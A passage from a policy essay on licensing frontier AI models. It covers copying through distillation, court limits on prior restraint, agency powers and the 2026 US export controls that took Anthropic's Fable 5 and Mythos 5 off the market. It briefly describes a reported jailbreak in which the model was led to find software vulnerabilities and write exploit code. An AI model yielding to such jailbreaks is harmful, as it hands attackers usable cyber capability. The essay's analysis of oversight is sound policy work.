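Copying weakens the case for licensing less than open-weight releases do. To distil a model, a rival needs a very large number of its answers, which it can't collect if the regulator has kept the model off the market. If followers depend on the leaders' outputs, holding back a dangerous model also delays its imitations. Approved models can still be copied, and a company that copies one can leave out its safeguards, so the regulator would have to consider what a copy could do as well as what the original would do for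 ordinary customers. It could also require licence holders to look for accounts that collect answers in bulk.

### Britain's fear of acting alone

On 6 December 2026 the British business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law to slow or regulate frontier AI. He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and making the risks go away, Corbett (2026) reports in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*. Reynolds told the BBC that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models if it took such a legal step, and that no single country could pass such a law alone. Constantin (2026) reports in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* that he also opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty.

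Britain could lose the AI Security Institute's early access to American models as well as its own access as a customer. Constantin writes that officials fear a new regulator could end that early access. The institute's hardest hacking test had just produced some of the best public evidence about two OpenAI models. If a law led developers to stop cooperating, Britain would know less about the danger the law was meant to control.

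The argument works for a medium-sized country whose leading AI suppliers are abroad. A developer that dislikes a British rule can give up British customers and keep the rest. The argument applies much less well to the United States, because American developers would lose their home market, and their data centres and staff would still be under American law. Reynolds also goes too far in suggesting that no single country could legislate. The Labour MP Liam Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. He is right, as long as Parliament accepts that some products may not be sold there. If a group of countries adopted the same rule, developers would have less reason to leave any one of them.

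### After the licence is granted

A developer that obtains a licence may still ignore its conditions. In a study that Carpenter and Ezell cite, drug companies had met only 26 of 85 commitments to further research (31 per cent) after five years, and had submitted results for another eight that were awaiting review.

Those figures come from the FDA, a regulator with a century of experience that knows the companies it oversees well. The likely reason is that the agency loses much of its leverage once a drug is on sale. A company that delays a study keeps its income, and withdrawing a useful medicine over missing paperwork would hurt patients. An AI agency would have the same difficulty if a hospital or bank already relied on a model whose developer had skipped its retests.

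The agency would have leverage over developers that need approval for future models. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a drug company has good reason to behave well with its regulator because its future profits depend on getting new drugs approved. The agency could refuse to consider a developer's next model until the developer had finished the tests it promised for the last one. This threat would matter within months, because AI developers release models far more often than drug companies release medicines. It would be weaker against a company that had already released an open-weight model and had no plans for another.

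Private insurers also help enforce the licensing of medicines, because they usually pay only for listed products that a recognised provider prescribes, which leaves little legitimate money in unapproved drugs. AI has no equivalent, although cloud companies could play a similar part if the law made them check a customer's licence before a large training run. Neither insurers nor cloud companies would catch a developer that used an unlicensed model on its own computers. *Certified Safe* lists this kind of unsanctioned deployment first among the challenges to its scheme, and recommends better tracking of computation and stronger protection for employees who report it.

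### Is releasing a model protected speech?

In the United States, a developer could also challenge the licence in court. The First Amendment protects speech, and courts are suspicious of any rule that makes people get permission before they speak. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect courts to treat the parts of an AI system differently. The First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write, read and discuss them. It probably doesn't protect a model's parameters, because they instruct a machine and nobody reads them as an expression of ideas. The text that a person produces with a model probably counts as that person's speech.

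The main precedent for software comes from the 1990s, when Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to export his encryption program, Snuffle. A federal court agreed that the rule restrained his speech. On appeal, the judges distinguished code that people use to exchange ideas from code that only a machine reads. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the Supreme Court had not settled the question when Mark and Scher wrote. They advise lawmakers to assume strong speech protection, so that a law survives even if their reading of the cases is wrong.

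On that assumption, a licence to release a model would be what lawyers call an administrative prior restraint. Courts allow one only with four safeguards:

- clear standards for approving or refusing
- prompt decisions
- review by a court
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal

The burden on the government conflicts with the strong form of licensing. A rule that let the agency block a model by not answering would also violate the requirement for prompt decisions. But a law could still require the developer to supply all the tests and the agency to defend any refusal before a judge. American drug law worked much like this from 1938 to 1962. The agency would find it harder to win doubtful cases under such a law.

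Courts may drop the four safeguards if a rule is neutral about content, meaning it doesn't single out particular topics or opinions. The government then has to show only that the rule is substantially related to an important interest. A limit on a model's ability to break into computers might count as neutral, since hacking is an action. A rule against explaining how to make a biological weapon restricts a topic, so it would probably have to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which is a much harder test.

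The government can sometimes justify restricting speech. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching even peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups, without proof that the two groups in the case were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher think the same reasoning could support restrictions on models that help people make biological weapons, but that some courts might find the danger of losing control of AI too abstract. This is another reason to limit a licence requirement to a few specific threats.

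Barnett thinks governments would need to restrict research for a licence requirement to last, but those restrictions would be the hardest part to defend in court, much harder than a licence for models. To stop a publication in advance, the government must show that it would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979 a judge blocked a magazine article about how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

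### What an agency can do without Congress

No federal agency has clear power to license frontier models. The FDA can regulate AI in medical devices and the FAA can regulate it in aircraft, but neither can stop the release of a general-purpose model. The National Institute of Standards and Technology can write standards but can't enforce them.

An agency that tried to require AI licences under an old law would probably lose in court. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide a "major question", meaning one of great economic or political importance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to an agency's own reading of an unclear law. Private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024, so Mark and Scher have no doubt that AI licensing would count as a major question.

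Biden's 2023 executive order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president put defence orders ahead of other contracts and collect information from companies. That may be enough to make developers report large training runs. But the act exists to secure supplies, and Mark and Scher think relying on it to keep a model off the market is too risky. Nobody challenged the order before Trump revoked it, so no court decided whether the act could be used this way. In 2026 the government used export controls against models already released.

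Even an agency with clear authority might be too slow to change the threshold. Before a major rule takes effect, a White House office can take up to 90 days to review the draft, the public usually has 30 to 60 days to comment, and the office can take up to another 90 days to review the final version. That is up to 240 days, not counting the time to write the rule or answer the comments. If the computation needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, it would fall by a factor of about 4.5 in that time.

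### Drafting a law that could survive

Congress could avoid many of these problems by being specific. Mark and Scher say a law should name the powers it grants, including any power to stop a training run, the publication of a model's parameters or customers' access to a model on a company's servers. It should define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins, so that a company can't later argue that the agency took away a right without a fair hearing. The agency would also have to publish its criteria and explain how the evidence supports each refusal, because courts overturn decisions that are arbitrary or ignore an important part of the problem.

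Congress can also exempt some rules from White House review and public comment. Courts already allow agencies to skip the comment period for good cause. They accepted a 2003 rule on revoking pilots' certificates for security reasons, even though the government issued it more than a year after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A general exemption would let an AI agency impose almost any rule without hearing objections first. A narrower one could cover only changes to the compute threshold, which have to be made quickly, and leave the safety standards to the ordinary process.

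The law would need a deadline for each application and a rule for what happens when the agency misses it. Automatic approval would repeat the weakness of the 1938 drug act, while an indefinite wait would invite a First Amendment challenge. Congress could instead require the agency to go to court by the deadline to keep a model off the market, and let a judge delay the release for a short, fixed period while hearing the case.

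## Can a government be trusted with the power to refuse?

Deadlines and judges matter because an agency that can refuse a release has great power over the company applying. Officials could clear a friendly company's model in a week and delay a critic's for months. They could also make approval depend on what a chatbot tells people about the government. Even if the industry has not captured the agency, politicians could do this for their own ends and use a real safety concern to hide their motives.

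Supporters of licensing reply that the law can limit such abuse by making officials publish their standards, decide by a deadline, give written reasons and defend them in court. In 2026 the American government forced one company to withdraw its best models and persuaded another to limit a launch, although Congress had passed no law on AI releases. Those events are the best available test of both arguments.

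### A court finds retaliation

The strongest evidence of abuse comes from a dispute over military contracts. The Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps declare it essential to national security and force it to provide its models without the restrictions. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could no longer do business with the company.

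In August Judge Rita Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising its views. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government's entire rationale was a four-page memorandum, which officials wrote after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The officials conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin also held that the government should have given the company a hearing before acting.

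Supporters of licensing can fairly say that the courts did their job. Fortune (2026) reported that Lin had temporarily blocked the label and Trump's order earlier in the case. Anthropic had less success in Washington, where it challenged a second rule that the Pentagon had used for the same purpose. In April, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (Metz, 2026) reported that the appeals court had not stopped the label. That case was still pending when Lin ruled.

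The dispute was about what the government and its contractors buy, not what a company may release. But a licensing law would give similar officials a more direct way to hurt a company they disliked.

### An order that denied creating a licence

In May the White House drafted an executive order that would have set up a review of frontier models lasting up to 90 days before release. Trump called off the signing on 21 May because he feared the order would hold back American companies. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes the review as mandatory, while Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) reports that it would have been voluntary. The second account is more likely, because Neil Chilson, the critic of AI licences, wrote that the leaked draft rejected mandatory licensing, as the final order did.

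Trump signed the final version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists its aims as stronger cybersecurity, protection of critical infrastructure and continued American leadership in AI. The official text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models have enough hacking ability to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners, whom the government helps to choose. The public might have to wait longer than 30 days because the partners get the model first, although people often describe the period as 30 days before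 public release.

Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This protects developers less than it seems to, because it limits only that section, and other clauses preserve agencies' powers under existing laws and prevent anyone from using the order to sue the government. Ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers.

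### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks. On 12 June the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, barring it from giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model without a licence. News Times (2026), reprinting a Bloomberg story, reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone, including Americans.

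Lutnick's letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round the model's safeguards.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, gave the fullest version of the government's case. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts his claim that a partner trusted by both sides, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that Anthropic refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw Fable. Sacks considered the flaw serious enough to make a cyber weapon usable, and called the export controls a reluctant last resort. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that the government had based the decision on its own evaluation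 of the risks (S&P Global, 2026).

Anthropic thought the flaw was minor. It explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Amazon's researchers had got Fable to find several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could spot the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same code. The company ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. But it also reported that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had examined Fable's old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Kessler had named that centre as the place where the department assesses models.

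Lutnick removed the controls in stages. On 26 June he let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocked more harmless requests. The company had also promised the government earlier access to future models.

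### Was the restriction justified?

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* is strongly critical, but it accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model and that another administration might have done the same here. On 12 June nobody could be sure that the reported technique was the worst one available. Hundreds of millions of people could use Fable, and a serious flaw might have done damage within days. If officials expected better evidence within a fortnight, the value of waiting for it supports a short pause.

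How much the pause achieved depends on what attackers could do without Fable. If the other models on sale could find the same flaws, the pause barely hindered attackers. Ordinary users could switch to those models too, so the pause harmed them less than losing all access to AI would have. Network defenders had a better reason to complain because, by Anthropic's account, no other model matched Mythos 5 at their work.

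The secrecy is harder to defend than the pause. Lutnick could have published the test that Anthropic had to pass without telling attackers how the jailbreak worked. Because he did not, outsiders could not tell whether the controls were a reasonable precaution or a second round of punishment, and an honest government would have had as much reason as its critics to want the record published. Hegseth celebrated the controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. *Just Security*'s "Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic 'Export Controls Directive'" noted that it was unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic. Two weeks later, officials asked OpenAI to limit a release as well, which makes a simple vendetta less likely, but the public evidence does not settle the motive.

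### From one order to a practice

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but on 26 June it announced that, at the government's request, it would begin with a small group of partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company had shared the partners' names with the government, while *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* says the government had approved them. OpenAI objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

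No law required OpenAI to wait, but the company had just seen the government take a competitor's models off the market. Kessler soon told the House committee that developers now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's voluntary process. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

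The Center for American Progress argues that these steps amount to de facto licensing, in which the government controls releases as it would under a licensing law, but without such a law. The description is fair, because officials decided when two leading models could reach the public and who could use them first, and threatened to act against companies that did not cooperate. The system is still looser than formal licensing, because a developer that releases a model without asking breaks no published rule.

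The administration finished its voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. CBS News reported in September that it was still hidden. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered or who had access to it. Conner also wrote the Center's critique, so the two judgments are not independent, but the secrecy is not in dispute. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

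### Can there be a burden of proof without a standard?

The table puts the five questions to the executive order and to the letter that Anthropic received.

| | Executive Order 14409 | Letter of 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The NSA finds that a model's hacking ability passes a classified threshold | The commerce secretary decides to restrict two named models |
| Who must show what | The developer need not show anything, but may offer access | Anthropic, that it has dealt with a danger the letter does not describe |
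| Standard | Classified for coverage; none for release | None published |
| Who decides | The NSA on coverage; the developer on release | The commerce secretary |
| If the regulator is silent | The developer may release the model | Foreign nationals stay locked out |

OpenAI's case falls between the two columns. It could legally have released GPT-5.6 without an answer, but it waited for one.

In one sense Anthropic bore the burden of proof, since its models would have stayed off the market if it had shown nothing. But a company can meet that burden only if it can find out how much proof is enough. If Lutnick wanted Anthropic to block the reported technique nine times out of ten, the new filter passed easily. But he might have wanted proof that no jailbreak could ever work, which Anthropic suspected no developer could provide. The company had no way to know where between these extremes the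 standard lay, so it was asking an official for permission rather than proving a case.

On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick what evidence he had required, what would make him lift the controls, who would decide, and whether he had held other companies' models to the same standard (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). A licensing law would have to answer all of these questions before the first application arrived.

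A classified standard is better than none. If developers can read the August framework and officials apply the same threshold to each of them, developers have a burden they can meet, although the public can't check whether officials are being fair. Some secrecy is reasonable because developers could otherwise train a model to pass the exact questions, and schools publish the syllabus and the pass mark but not the exam paper for the same reason.

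### China's test of what a model may say

China has required approval for public AI services since August 2023. Its Interim Measures for generative AI apply to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Before offering one to the public, a company must carry out a security assessment and file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Officials test the service and can keep it off the market, so the process works as approval regulation, though it is usually translated as "registration". Research and internal use are exempt.

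Political control was part of this system from the start. The Cyberspace Administration already policed online speech, and the trigger comes from rules it issued in 2018 for services such as forums and live streaming. The 2023 measures require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state.

A technical standard issued in February 2024 set numerical tests for those duties. It lists 31 risks, and the first group covers violations of socialist values, including damage to the country's image. Other groups cover discrimination, commercial offences and violations of people's rights. The company must ask its model at least 1,000 questions drawn from a larger bank, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a second bank of questions, which it should not answer. It may refuse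 no more than 5 per cent of a third bank, which includes questions about China's political system and history. To pass, a model therefore has to discuss politics in an approved way rather than avoid the subject altogether.

The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025. It publishes which services pass but not which fail, so outsiders cannot calculate a refusal rate. The process can also be opaque to applicants. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that officials were putting their own politically sensitive questions to models from companies including ByteDance and Alibaba. An employee of one AI company said the company had failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear, and that the process took months.

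These numbers weaken both sides' usual arguments. An approval system has not stopped Chinese companies from building strong models or launching hundreds of products. But China publishes far more of its standard than the United States does and still censors, so publishing a standard does not prevent abuse if the standard is political. Passing would also be weak evidence that a model poses no catastrophic risk, since a model could give 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000 and still be approved.

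China is weak evidence that an American licence would gradually lead to censorship, because China's government wanted to control speech from the start and its courts do not stop it. The comparison does support giving American licensing to an agency that does not regulate speech, and listing the few dangers that agency may consider. The Center for American Progress fears that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's political answers as a condition of release. It offers no evidence that they have done so, but outsiders would struggle to find out under an unpublished framework.

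### Safeguards for an American law

People who disagree about how strictly to regulate AI responded to the June order by calling for legislation. The libertarian Cato Institute urged Congress to pass a framework for AI, and Rozenshtein wanted one with meaningful standards and a defined process. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had already asked for a law two days before Lutnick's letter arrived. He proposed that qualified third parties test models for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three dangers. According to The Decoder, a government agency could then block or withdraw a model that posed unacceptable risks. Amodei also wanted "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

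The Center for American Progress suggests giving the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to compulsory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. It wants these limits to apply whatever legal power the government uses. Without that condition, officials could avoid a carefully written AI law by sending another export control letter.

Officials could publish each restriction, the law behind it, the standard they applied and a summary of the evidence, with secret details in a classified annex for Congress and the courts. This disclosure duty should cover requests as well as orders. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 because officials asked it to, and a law that covered only formal refusals would encourage officials to make informal requests instead. They should also have to compare the restricted model with similar models still on sale, which was the main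 point in dispute over Fable.

Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply with the controls on 12 June. The letter that ended the controls allowed Lutnick to reimpose them if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but it set no criteria and guaranteed no notice, hearing or appeal. Spencer Fane represented a customer that sued over the controls, so it was not a neutral observer, but its quotations from the letter support this reading. In an emergency, a hearing may have to come after the restriction, as it does when the government suspends approval of a drug that poses an imminent hazard.

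**Review by a court** would require a change in the law. Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 export control act from the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges strike down arbitrary agency decisions. Anthropic won against the Pentagon partly under the Administrative Procedure Act, but would have had to rely on narrower arguments against Lutnick.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raises good objections to the legal basis for Lutnick's restrictions. A user who sends a question to Fable never receives the model, and export rules have traditionally treated remote use of software as a service. Lutnick also relied on a rule about military intelligence in a few named countries to restrict people from all countries. The government could respond that rivals can copy a model from its answers, but the essay still finds the legal basis novel and uncertain.

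No judge decided the question. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an American company that used the models, sued on 23 June. According to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, the company dropped the case once access returned. A restriction that lasts 18 days can cost a developer a great deal and end before a court rules on it.

Congress could deal with this by requiring the government, rather than the company, to go to court. Officials could restrict a model immediately, but the restriction would expire after ten days unless a judge extended it. Under that rule, Lutnick would have had to defend his evidence by 22 June, in a closed hearing if necessary. But judges tend to defer to the government on national security. Lin acknowledged that she owed it deference, and ruled against the Pentagon because its record was very thin and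 its own conduct contradicted that record. If more careful officials prepared a better record, a judge might uphold an equally vindictive decision.

Letting Congress override a restriction is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can't cancel an executive decision by a vote of one chamber. Both chambers have to pass a measure and send it to the president, who can veto it. A president who had ordered the restriction probably would, and Congress would then need two-thirds of each chamber to prevail. Congress would have more power if restrictions expired automatically, because the president would need its consent to extend them. But Congress might be too slow to renew a restriction that was still needed, so the law would have to let a court extend it in the meantime.

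Most of these safeguards protect companies from unfair treatment by officials. They do much less about favoritism, because a favored company has no reason to complain and may be the only outsider that has seen the evidence. The Center for American Progress imagines a president quickly approving a model from a company in which his family has invested. To expose such a case, the agency would have to publish its reasons for approvals as well as refusals, and competitors or independent testers would need a right to challenge its decisions.
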